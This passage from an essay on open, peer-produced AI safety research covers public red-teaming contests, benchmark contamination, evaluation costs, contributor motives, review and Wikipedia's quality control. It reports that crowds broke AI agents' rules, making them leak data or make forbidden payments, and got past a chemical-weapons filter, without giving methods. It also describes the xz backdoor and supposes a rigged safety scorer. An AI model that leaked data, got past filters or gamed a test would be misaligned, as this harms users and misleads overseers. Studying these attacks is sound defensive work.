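In Benkler's terms, the project is still modular but does much less integration. Contributors no longer wait for a small staff to review their entries, but each user now has to judge the quality of new entries, and several users may check the same test.

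### Prizes for breaking a model

In public adversarial testing, often called red teaming, people try to make a model break its rules. They plan each attempt based on the model's last answer, whereas an ordinary evaluation puts the same questions to every model. In spring 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public red-teaming competition with UK AISI's support. Participants tried to get AI agents to leak data, make forbidden payments or break other rules. They made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

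That is a success rate of about 3.3 percent, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At 3.3 percent, the chance is 29 percent after ten attempts and 97 percent after a hundred. Real attackers also learn from their failures. In the competition, nearly all the agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

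A crowd can also find failures that nobody would have known to test for. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a filter that blocked questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Four of them got through all eight levels, one using a single method for every level, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes. If all 339 had failed, that would have shown only that these participants couldn't beat the filter in that time.

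Adversarial testing suits a crowd unusually well because attempts don't depend on one another, repeated effort does little harm, and organisers can often check a success by rerunning it. Contests with prizes aren't pure peer production, because prizes are a price signal, but participants do choose their own line of attack. Organisers also have to keep the models running and decide how much to publish, since a working attack on a current model is useful to criminals as well as researchers.

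### Why published questions wear out

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may score well by remembering them, a problem known as contamination. BIG-bench's organisers put a distinctive string of characters in their files so that developers could filter those files out. OpenAI nevertheless discovered in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench were in GPT-4's training data, and left the test out of its reported results.

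Contamination can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model can solve a share p of the questions without having memorised them, and has memorised a random share m. Its expected score is m + (1 − m)p. A model that can solve 40 percent and has memorised 30 percent will score 58 percent, ahead of a better model that can solve 50 percent and has memorised none. Developers can also make a test less informative without copying any of it, by adjusting a model until its score on that test rises.

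Evaluation questions complicate Benkler's argument that society has no need to ration information. The text of a published question is nonrival, but its value as a test depends on which models have learned from it. Once a developer trains on the question, nobody can use it to measure that model properly, and once it is on the web, it may be spoiled for most later models too. Sharing a secret test openly therefore uses up its value, so somebody has to ration access by deciding who may see it and when.

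One answer is to publish some of the questions and keep the rest private, which many benchmarks don't do. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no held-out set and another five had held out the wrong kind of task. But private questions are harder to check for mistakes. FutureHouse and Zhai's team could find faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read them, and outsiders can't do the same for its private set.

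Test questions are harder to keep secret when a model is closed, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. ARC Prize, a non-profit that sets abstract puzzles for AI, calls the set it uses for these models "semi-private". It can keep the questions for its annual competition more secret, because teams hand over their programs and the organisers run them offline. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries in 2025, and that the best solved 24 percent of the hidden tasks. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the best score on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, was 91.25 percent by December 2026, and all the winning programs were open source. So a secret test can support very open research, at least on programs small enough for the organisers to run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the competition's limit as $50 of compute for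 120 tasks, far too little for most frontier models.

Another answer is to keep replacing the problems. LiveCodeBench, for example, collects problems from programming contests along with their publication dates, so that a tester can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. All the problems can eventually be public. But somebody has to keep collecting new ones, and scores from different periods are hard to compare because the newer problems may be harder.

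A program can also generate fresh tasks whenever someone needs them, for instance by changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem. This method keeps the most in the open, since the program itself can be public. But a developer can use the program to produce unlimited practice material, and a model may then learn that family of problems without getting better at others. The method also works only where software can compute the right answer.

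### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small computer games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and how to win. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who received $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. Collecting this data is another part of an evaluation that is easy to divide among strangers, although ARC Prize paid its participants rather than relying on volunteers.

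The best frontier model scored 0.50 percent on the test when it came out in March 2026, according to R&D World. Eight months later, a model had a perfect score on one version.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
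| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Neither setup changes the weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these two features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3 percent, The Decoder reported, ahead of Claude Opus 5's score on the official setup.

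Outside researchers got an even bigger effect. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this method, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33 percent to 95.35 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's effect, because the researchers used more reasoning to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, and because anyone could study the games in advance. But those advantages can hardly explain a gap of 82 points.

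A score therefore describes a model together with its setup. ARC Prize now publishes both results, because the standard setup compares companies' models under equal conditions and the adapted one measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. François Chollet, who devised the puzzles, accepts different settings for different companies "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The higher score often matters more for safety. A low score on a poor setup is weak evidence that a model couldn't help with a cyberattack, because an attacker may find a better setup. Many outsiders can look for better setups in parallel, and Zeng's team did so without access to any model weights.

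Scores on other hard tests have approached the maximum as quickly as those on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100 percent on ExploitBench. Once models reach the top of a test, it can no longer rank them, even if every question has stayed secret.

### What a proper run costs

Writing a test takes expertise and time but little equipment, whereas running it on one model can cost thousands of dollars, mainly because of agents. An agent may read files, run commands and correct itself over dozens of steps, and the tester pays for every step.

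Some agent tests remain affordable, but others cost thousands of dollars. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of medical patients, ran Claude Opus 5 three times on each of 47 simulated cases for an estimated $770. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a related test with images can cost more than $2,200. *Video2World* (2026) compared nine methods on 222 tasks for about $9,700, plus 286 hours on a specialised processor to score the results. Hugging Face estimates that a single run of PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500.

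ARC-AGI-3 costs even more to run. GPT-6 Astra's best standard run cost $26,098 and its best adapted run cost $18,817. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort on each setup, and the twelve runs cost $358,503 in total. The run with no reasoning cost $49,791, more than either of the best runs, and scored 35.2 percent. In June, ARC Prize's leaderboard still excluded systems that cost $10,000 or more to run, and all twelve runs exceeded that limit.

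The broadest public comparison of agents was cheaper per run but included many more runs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of those benchmarks at about $800. A university group could afford that occasionally, but not for every new model and change of setup.

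Even these figures mostly cover only one attempt at each task, and an agent's results can vary between attempts. In one customer-service benchmark that Hugging Face describes, an agent's success rate fell from 60 percent on a single attempt to 25 percent when it had to succeed on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been 0.6⁸, or less than 2 percent. The agent must have been reliable on some tasks and failed always or unpredictably on others, a pattern that one attempt at each task cannot reveal. Running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

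Testers can make a question-and-answer test much cheaper by running only a small part of it, which often ranks models almost as well as the whole. Researchers have shrunk such tests by a factor of 100 to 200. For tests of agents, Hugging Face says costs fall by a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best, because each task still involves a long run. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On a test of web browsing, one agent scored 40 percent for $1,577 and another scored 42 percent for $171.

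Someone also has to read the transcripts, because some flaws in a test can't be seen from the score alone. In the original version of an airline-booking test, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks. On two of the nine benchmarks on one leaderboard, errors in the test environment affected about 40 percent of runs. Outsiders could divide up the reading, much as volunteers in Benkler's example divided the work of marking craters on Mars, but testers often publish only the final score.

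Publishing the full records would also save money. Hugging Face points out that companies, academics, auditors and journalists keep paying to run the same models on the same tests. Processor time is a rival good, but any number of people can use the record of a run, so one group could pay for the run and everyone else could study the result. Every Eval Ever, a community project, has a common format for such records and tools that convert results from Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness. However, a full transcript usually includes the question, and often enough of the solution for a model to learn from it, so publishing transcripts would spoil tests that rely on secret questions.

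## Why people contribute and how credit works

Outsiders could easily divide up the work of reading transcripts and fixing exam questions, but they have to want to do it. Economists who first studied free software wondered why anyone would spend months on a product and then give it away. Benkler answered that people work for several rewards at once. He wrote these rewards as an equation, which helps show when a project should pay its contributors and when money would put them off.

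### The reward equation

The total reward R that a person expects from an activity is

R = M(s) + H + SP(p, jalt).

The letters in brackets change the size of the term in front of them. M is money, and s (for satiation) is how quickly additional money loses value for that person. H is the enjoyment of the activity itself. SP is the social and psychological reward, such as respect, company or the sense of having done something worthwhile.

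The factor p describes how the presence of money changes this social reward. At a dinner party p is negative, because a guest who takes out a checkbook will probably not be invited again. In professional sport it is positive, because high pay is a mark of respect. The last factor, jalt (short for jealousy and altruism), describes how a contributor feels about other people's pay.

If p is zero or positive, an offer of money makes any activity more attractive. If p is negative, the effect of money depends on s as well:

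| | Extra money matters a lot to the person (low s) | Extra money matters little (high s) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment badly damages the social reward | Could go either way | Much less willing |
| Payment slightly damages the social reward | Much more willing | Little change |

People who aren't rich can also have a high s. Benkler points out that most people who relax after the day's work could be earning more in a second job, so extra money evidently matters less to them during those hours. A programmer who labels data in the evening may therefore react badly to an offer of payment that a student with rent to pay would welcome.

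Some work is possible only without pay, because arranging the payment would cost more than the work is worth. Benkler's condition for such work is

Cₘ > V > Cₛₚ and H + SP − Cₛₚ > 0.

V is the value of one contribution. Cₘ is the cost of arranging payment, which includes agreeing on a price and enforcing the contract, and Cₛₚ is the cost of arranging social rewards, for instance by running a leaderboard. Here are two examples in which all the amounts are invented:

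| | Five-minute labelling task | Six-month replication study |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the contribution, V | $0.50 | $60,000 |
| Cost of arranging payment, Cₘ | $2.00 | $5,000 |
| Cost of arranging social rewards, Cₛₚ | $0.05 | $500 |
| Enjoyment, H | $0.20 | $8,000 |
| Social reward, SP | $0.10 | $10,000 |
| Is Cₘ > V > Cₛₚ? | Yes | No |
| H + SP − Cₛₚ | $0.25 | $17,500 |

The labelling task meets both parts of the condition, but technology can make either part fail. A platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays strangers small sums for small tasks, might cut Cₘ to ten cents, which would make paying people worthwhile. Automation lowers V instead. If a machine can write an equally good label for a fiftieth of a cent, the price Paulo and colleagues estimated, a human label is worth no more than that, which is far below the cost of running the leaderboard. People might still enjoy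 the task, as players of the Neuronpedia game did, but nobody would have a reason to organise it for the labels.

The replication study fails the first part because its value easily justifies the paperwork of paying someone. It passes the second part, but that does not mean anyone will do it for free. The condition leaves out what the contributor gives up. Benkler handles this separately by assuming that people compare R across everything they could be doing. Suppose the researcher could instead take a job that pays $50,000 over the six months and brings enjoyment and respect worth another $5,000. Counting money at face value, the job is worth $55,000 and the unpaid replication $18,000. A stipend of $40,000 would raise the replication to $58,000, slightly more than the job. But if colleagues thought less of paid replications and SP fell to $2,000, the total would be $50,000 and the researcher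 would take the job.

Actual stipends are about this size. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, announced that it was offering its autumn 2026 fellows $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for compute. At those rates, a six-month study would cost $78,000, including $48,000 for compute. Enthusiastic researchers may accept a smaller stipend, but they would still need the full compute budget.

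### Does visible credit make people contribute?

Reputation is the most common explanation for unpaid work on free software. Benkler noticed that it poorly fits two of the most successful projects, Apache and the Free Software Foundation, which did not publish the names of individual contributors. He allowed that insiders might know who had done what, or that the fame of a few leaders might be reward enough. People who wanted credit may also have gone elsewhere.

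Benkler's handbook chapter cites some evidence for this last idea. Belenzon and Schankerman compared contributions to projects with different licences and found that people who cared more about reputation and job prospects contributed more to large projects with company sponsors. Surveys of programmers are more mixed. One by Lakhani and colleagues emphasised intellectual stimulation and learning, while another by Ghosh and colleagues put reciprocity first, with learning close behind. But people may not know how much they want recognition, or may not like to admit it, so experiments are more informative than surveys.

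Wikipedia's editors can give one another a barnstar, an award that appears on the recipient's user page. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, selected the most productive 1 percent from a list of 144,120 active editors, leaving out anyone who already had a barnstar. They gave one to 100 editors chosen at random and compared them with 100 others. Over the next 90 days, the median recipient made 1.94 times as many edits as in the 30 days before the award, compared with 1.21 times for the median editor without one, a difference of 60 percent. Since 90 days is three times as long as 30, both groups had slowed down, but the barnstar made recipients slow down less.

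Twelve of the recipients later received barnstars from other editors, compared with two in the control group. These twelve had been no more productive than the other recipients, which suggests that recognition attracts more recognition whether or not the work has improved.

In 2014 Restivo and van de Rijt reported giving barnstars to less active editors, in two further groups of 200. The awards did not increase their work, and recipients in these groups tended to leave Wikipedia sooner. A project that gave everyone badges might therefore lose some of the people it wanted to encourage.

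Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, got a better result in an 11-month experiment with 4,007 newcomers to the German Wikipedia. After filtering out vandals and advertisers, she chose 150 people at random each month to receive an award called the Edelweiss with Star. The award raised the share still active a month later by 20 percent, and recipients remained more likely to be active throughout the following year. Editors mostly work under pseudonyms, so the award could not help their careers.

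The two results may differ because the Edelweiss came from a committee of respected editors and had a public list of winners, whereas a barnstar usually comes from one person. Newcomers may also be less sure that they belong. According to Scientific American's *What Makes Wikipedia's Volunteer Editors Volunteer?*, Gallus attributes the effect mainly to feeling part of the community rather than to public recognition.

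So recognition causes some people to contribute more, even when it has no career value and does not name them as authors. It seems to matter most to the heaviest contributors. Algan and colleagues, whose work Benkler's chapter also describes, had 850 Wikipedia editors play economic games and compared the results with their editing. Editors who returned favours in the games generally edited more. Among the top contributors, returning favours was no longer associated with more editing, but a taste for displaying awards was. This matters for research because a few skilled people may do most of the work.

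### Credit in AI research

For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Johan Linåker and colleagues asked 17 developers from 14 language-model projects why they took part. The reasons were social, economic and technical, and often mixed. Developers wanted to keep AI from being concentrated in a few companies, to have models that worked in Thai or Polish, to learn, and to gain the respect of their peers. Some wanted to reproduce closed models in the open. A developer at Masakhane, a volunteer project for African languages, said that other researchers use and cite open work more, which helps academics get promoted. The National Library of Norway publishes what it can because taxpayers fund it. BAAI, a research institute in Beijing, finds that openness helps it recruit people who might otherwise join a company.

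Seventeen interviews can show the range of motives but not how common each one is. The interviewees came from established projects, so people who tried to contribute and gave up are missing. Preventing harm from AI is not on the list of motives. That may be only because the interviewees were building language models rather than testing them for dangers, but it is a reason not to assume that safety researchers have the same mix of motives.

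Safety researchers can earn credit in several ways. Authorship is the most familiar, and both BIG-bench and Humanity's Last Exam offered it in return for test questions. A code repository records who changed what, which an employer can inspect, but it doesn't record who spent a month discovering that an approach didn't work. Researchers can also earn credit by posting on internet forums. When MATS surveyed 72 of its former fellows in 2024, 68 percent had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers discuss their work. A post can bring comments within hours, and this reward takes the community almost no effort to provide.

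For people who want to do the work full-time, the most valuable credit is whatever gets them a fellowship or a job. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places at MATS in summer 2026, so the field has plenty of willing people. In 2025, MATS asked former fellows how the programme had helped them. Of 123 respondents, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Three of these four most common answers concern how other people see the fellow, although the survey was voluntary and probably drew more responses from satisfied and successful people.

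Public credit works best when strangers can judge the work for themselves, and in a new field they often can't. Employers trust a mentor's private reference instead, which someone who did equally good work alone may lack even if they published it.

### Necessary work that earns little credit

Robert Glass, a critic of free software, compared recruiting its programmers to Tom Sawyer's trick of getting his friends to whitewash a fence. He predicted that operating-system projects would eventually die because too many important tasks were not fun. Linux survived, with help from companies that paid engineers to work on it. But Glass was right that enjoyment and prestige are poor guides to what a project needs.

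In safety research, replications, null results and documentation are useful but bring their authors little credit. Suppose that ten teams are each about to spend a month on a method that doesn't work. If one team publishes its failure early enough, it can save the others nine months of work in total. It gets very little credit for this, because the teams that benefit most drop the idea and so never write a paper that would cite the failure. Similarly, documentation saves each user an hour, but few users think to thank the person who wrote it.

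In the equation, this is work with a high V but low H and SP. Benkler argues that social rewards are especially useful for activities that mostly benefit other people, because the market underpays for them. Basic science has long depended on honour for this reason. A research community could therefore give replications more prestige, and Gallus's experiment offers some hope that this would work. Her award also increased the share of newcomers who did tedious coordination and maintenance behind the scenes, although nobody had promised them a reward for it.

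However, the Wikipedia experiments mostly counted activity, and an award for the number of replications might produce many easy ones. Another approach is to reduce the effort instead of raising the reward, as Zach Goldfine's replication tools do. Researchers need much less encouragement to repeat an experiment if it takes a weekend instead of half a year.

### From open work into companies

Much of the reward for open work comes later, as a job. MATS reports that about 80 percent of the 446 people who have been through its programme now work in AI safety or security and that around 10 percent have co-founded safety startups. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent of respondents worked on alignment and 1.4 percent, or one person, on capabilities, which means making models more powerful. MATS later listed two more people working on capabilities, who had answered too late to be counted and would have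 raised the share to three out of 74, or about 4 percent. One of the three was helping safety startups, another was on Anthropic's pretraining team (which trains the company's base models), and the third combined pretraining with alignment there, so the line between safety and capabilities is not sharp.

These figures are reassuring about whether fellows stay in safety research, but they are weak evidence of whether the fellows' work stays open. They count a former fellow who runs confidential tests inside a company as working in AI safety, the same as one who publishes everything.

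Companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic's offers four months of work at $3,850 a week, with about $15,000 a month for compute, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, a summary of the scheme. More than 40 percent of the first group later joined Anthropic full-time. Fellows also publish research. In one project that Anthropic describes, a model with a preference for owls generated number sequences, and a second model trained on them developed the same preference, but only if both had started from the same base model. Other fellows released tools for tracing a model's internal steps. So a company can pay for research that anyone may use, but once a fellow becomes an employee, the company decides how much of the later work to release.

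People have also moved from open projects into companies. More than 1,000 contributors built an open language model in the BigScience Workshop, and some of them later took its code and techniques to the AI companies Mistral and Cohere. The code stayed public, but those contributors had less time for open work.

Not all of that time is a loss, because the prospect of a job is one reason people spend months on open research, and without it there would be less open work. Some of those who leave also keep teaching. MATS's mentors include researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

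Career hopes may do more harm by influencing what people study. Someone who wants to join a particular laboratory has a reason to choose questions that interest its staff and to be careful about criticising its models. Belenzon and Schankerman found that career-minded programmers favoured company-backed projects, which makes this plausible but doesn't show that it happens in safety research.

### Does money drive volunteers away?

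Psychologists and economists call it crowding out when a payment weakens the other reasons for doing something. Gallus cites research in which small payments often worked less well than none at all. Benkler's handbook chapter adds that payment can change who takes part, as people who came for the cause leave and others arrive for the money. He mentions Weblogs Inc., one of several sites that tried to improve on volunteer projects by paying their top contributors, and failed. (Businesses fail for many reasons, so this is weak evidence.)

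Free software is the main counterexample, since paid and unpaid programmers have worked on the same projects for decades. Alexy and Leitner found that payment need not crowd out unpaid work if the community regards payment as normal and keeps it separate from control of the project. A company can then pay an engineer to improve the software without gaining the right to decide what other contributors do.

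The source of the money also matters. Benkler observes that a peer-reviewed grant adds to an academic's prestige, while payment from an interested party can make an article look like a lawyer's brief. A fellowship that accepts one applicant in 18 is more like the grant, so p is probably positive. A fee from an AI company for testing its model is more like payment from an interested party, and colleagues may trust the result less even if the work is excellent.

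For research that takes months, crowding out is a much smaller worry than the lack of a salary. The risk is greater for small tasks that people do in the evening, where a few cents would add almost nothing to their income and might make contributing feel like badly paid work.

Contributors may also resent others making money from what they gave away. In the early years of the commercial internet, volunteers moderated discussion boards for the online service AOL, and some appear to have left when they realised they were making the company more valuable. This was hardly a problem in free software, even though some contributors made billions while the leaders of major projects earned "nothing but honor". Benkler wondered whether contributors would have stayed as content if Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, had sold it himself.

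One explanation is that free-software contributors lose nothing when a company profits, because they can still use the whole program. Wide use may even improve their reputations. Some licences, such as the GNU General Public License, also require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. An open licence similarly protected contributors to the travel guide Wikitravel. When they came to dislike its owner's policies, they copied the articles and started again as Wikivoyage.

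Safety researchers have only part of this protection. An open evaluation stays open after a company has used it, but a licence on the test does not oblige the company to share the model it tested or the score. How much contributors mind will depend on what they wanted. Someone who hoped to make models safer has succeeded if a company uses their test to find and fix a fault. Someone who thinks the company shouldn't be building the model may feel that they have helped it to sell a dangerous product. Benkler guessed that people would be more willing to give their time to NASA or a non-profit than to a debugging site run by Microsoft. If he was right, a non-profit could attract more volunteers to a set of safety tests than an AI company could, even if companies were the main users of the tests.

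## Checking contributions and combining them

A project that attracts many volunteers still has to check their contributions and combine the good ones. Benkler considers this integration a central limit on peer production and describes four ways to do it.

Linux uses hierarchical review. A programmer sends a change to the maintainer responsible for that part of the system, who passes good changes upwards, and Linus Torvalds decides what goes into the official version. Slashdot, a technology news site, relied on peer review. Its software picked regular users as moderators and gave each five points to use within three days to raise or lower the ratings of other people's comments. Readers could hide comments rated below a level they chose. Other users judged the moderators' decisions in random batches of ten, and moderators with poor enough marks lost the role.

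Wikipedia depends heavily on shared norms. Its editors agree that an article should present all views of a subject fairly, and anyone may remove text that breaks this rule. Clickworkers averaged its contributors' answers. Averaging takes very little work but needs many answers to the same well-defined question, so it can't combine fifty essays on why a language model deceives its users. Benkler says that academic science usually combines hierarchy, peer review and norms, and most safety research has to do the same.

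### When checking costs more than it is worth

Benkler sets a lower limit on useful contributions: adding one to the project must cost less than it is worth. Reviewers usually have to spend their time before they know whether an item is any good. Suppose people submit N items, a share g of them is good, each review takes t hours and each good item saves the project v hours of work. The net gain in hours is then

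N(gv − t).

More submissions help if g is greater than t/v. If g is smaller, every additional submission makes the project worse off on average. With half-hour reviews and four hours saved per good item, the break-even share is 12.5 percent:

| Submissions | Share that is good | Hours saved | Hours of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 100 | 5% | 20 | 50 | −30 |
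| 200 | 5% | 40 | 100 | −60 |

The times are invented, but the shares are close to real ones from curl, a free data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. In *The pressure* (2026) and earlier posts, curl's founder Daniel Stenberg writes that the share of its security reports describing real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15 percent to below 5 percent in 2025.

The formula assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they let a harmful item through, the damage has to be subtracted from the total, and one bad item can outweigh thousands of good ones.

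### Testing a claim about a model

Programmers keep reviews short with test suites, collections of small programs that run the software and compare its results with the correct ones. A reviewer can run the suite in minutes and see whether a change has broken anything. A claim such as "these components make the model copy a name" is harder to check because nobody has a known correct answer to compare it with.

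Researchers often start with ablation, which means disabling a component to see whether the behaviour stops. This can make an important component look unimportant if other components take over its role. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they disabled the attention heads (parts that move information between words) that supply "Mary", other heads took over and the model did almost as well as before.

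A control applies the same method where it ought to find nothing. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the resulting features got explanation scores similar to those of features from trained models. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Researchers also need to repeat the experiment on other text and other models.

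These checks can take a long time even for tiny networks. In February 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda published an explanation of how small networks learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. They concluded that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Ten months later Dashiell Stander and three colleagues, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, found that such networks instead sort permutations into cosets, which are sets of related permutations, and work out the answer from those. A network that uses cosets also produces patterns that fit the matrix explanation, so the patterns alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

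In October 2024, twenty months after the original paper, Wilson Wu and three colleagues found structure that both teams had missed. They also devised a check closer to a test suite by turning their explanation into a calculation that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network without trying every input. The guarantee is weak if the explanation is poor. They could guarantee at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained on permutations of five objects. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. These networks had only one hidden layer, and such calculations become much harder for larger models.

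Another correction took five months. In October 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a network trained on moves in the board game Othello keeps track of the board, but in a form that simple linear methods could not read well. Nanda, who was not on their team, showed in March 2023 that a linear method works if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. He used the model Li's team had released, and later wrote a paper on the result with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors.

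Both corrections came from specialists who had a different idea about what to look for, so a larger crowd of casual reviewers would probably not have helped. Open models and code helped because the critics didn't need anyone's permission. But these cases can't show how often published explanations are wrong, since errors go unrecorded when nobody rechecks a claim.

### What quality control did to Wikipedia

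Strict checking can also drive away the people a project needs. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) examined whether newcomers had become worse or Wikipedia had become harder to join. With help from Wikipedia volunteers, they judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. The share who meant well fell from 92.2 percent in early 2005 to 79.8 percent in early 2006, then stayed roughly constant. Newcomers had therefore stopped getting worse about a year before the number of editors began to fall.

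The treatment of well-meaning newcomers changed more. Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share who had an edit reverted (completely undone) in their first session rose from 6.1 to 18.2 percent. The share who were still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6 to 11.7 percent.

Those first-session reverts can explain only part of the fall. If every newcomer with a reverted edit left, 27.3 percent of the others must have stayed in 2006 to give the overall figure of 25.6 percent. Had the same share of the others stayed in 2007, the overall figure would have been 22.3 percent, a drop of 3.3 percentage points instead of 13.9. Deleted articles, later reverts and automated warnings may account for some of the rest. Using a statistical model, Halfaker and colleagues also found that newcomers became less likely to stay as the years passed, after allowing for rejection.

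Software made rejection faster and less personal. Among well-meaning newcomers whose edits were reverted, the share reverted by editors using special tools rose from zero in 2006 to 40 percent by 2010. If a newcomer then started a discussion, editors using one such tool, Huggle, replied 7 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent in 2010 for editors who reverted by hand. Halfaker and colleagues found that well-meaning newcomers were even less likely to stay after a tool-assisted revert, though that result was barely statistically significant.

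Suh and colleagues had suggested in 2009 that the encyclopedia was filling up, which left less for newcomers to do. But only 0.36 percent of articles had a "good" rating at the time of Halfaker's study. Others suspected Facebook and smartphones, which spread in the same years. Community Data Science's *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018) reports that 769 other wikis rose and declined at similar ages but in different calendar years, which makes the Facebook and smartphone explanation unlikely. These wikis had too few bots to test the effect of automated tools, and the researchers admit that nobody has satisfactorily explained the pattern.

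Quality control also did a great deal of good. By 2012 one Wikipedia bot was removing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, half of them within five seconds. Benjamin Mako Hill, a co-author of the study of 769 wikis, once opposed any limits on contributions but now considers some reasonable. In *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*, Joseph (2025) reports his team's analysis of a fan site that had made contributing harder. The changes kept out more than 70 percent of the bad content, but good content fell by 20 to 40 percent, a drop nobody in the community had noticed.

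Whether such a filter is worthwhile depends on who is contributing. Suppose it blocks 70 percent of bad items and 30 percent of good ones, with the same review times and values as before. If only 5 of 100 submissions are good, the filter cuts the project's loss from 30 hours to 2. If 80 are good, it reduces the gain from 270 hours to 193. Wikipedia was probably nearer to the second situation, although well-meaning people can still make bad edits. The calculation leaves out the later work of people who would have stayed if the filter hadn't blocked them.

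Newcomers are hard to win back. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) describes an experiment with 244,060 newcomers in 27 language editions, some of whom got a homepage with suggested tasks. Those who got the homepage were slightly more likely than the others to make a first edit, but no more likely to stay. Gallus's award for newcomers had worked better.

As a project ages, its early members may also gain more control over the rules. Wikipedia's editors accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies in 2005 and 24 of 348 in 2006, and by 2011 people were proposing only 16 a year. Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), studied 683 wikis outside Wikipedia. They tested whether, as wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and existing administrators did more of the governing and undid more edits by experienced contributors. They found strong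 evidence that early leaders consolidate their power.

An earlier study of Wikipedia itself, by Konieczny in 2009, reached the opposite conclusion. Administrators who undo more edits may also be protecting quality rather than their own position. But concentrated power is risky if the wrong people get it. Far-right nationalists took over every administrative post on the Croatian Wikipedia and banned people who disagreed, and Hill says the community took ten years to put this right. In safety research, a small group of reviewers who had invented the standard methods could make those methods hard to challenge, even without meaning to.

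### The xz backdoor

Review is hardest when a skilled contributor means harm. Most versions of Linux include xz, a set of compression tools that Lasse Collin maintained for years, largely alone. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes. The following spring, several accounts with almost no other history complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to bring in another maintainer. He replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and was soon publishing releases.

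In February 2024, after more than two years of apparently ordinary work, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. The malicious code was in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the downloadable package but not in the public code repository, where reviewers normally look. On vulnerable servers, anyone with the attacker's secret key could run commands through the remote-login program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor five weeks after the release because logins on his test machine took half a second too long. By then it had mainly reached test versions and fast-updating versions of Linux.

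Freund could trace the fault because the software was open, but no one had caught it in review. Jia Tan's good contributions had earned enough trust that close checking seemed unnecessary, and Collin had little time for it anyway. Someone maintaining a popular safety evaluation could do similar damage by making its scorer slightly too lenient. Users would be less likely to notice because there would be no obvious symptom like slow logins.

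### Machine-written contributions

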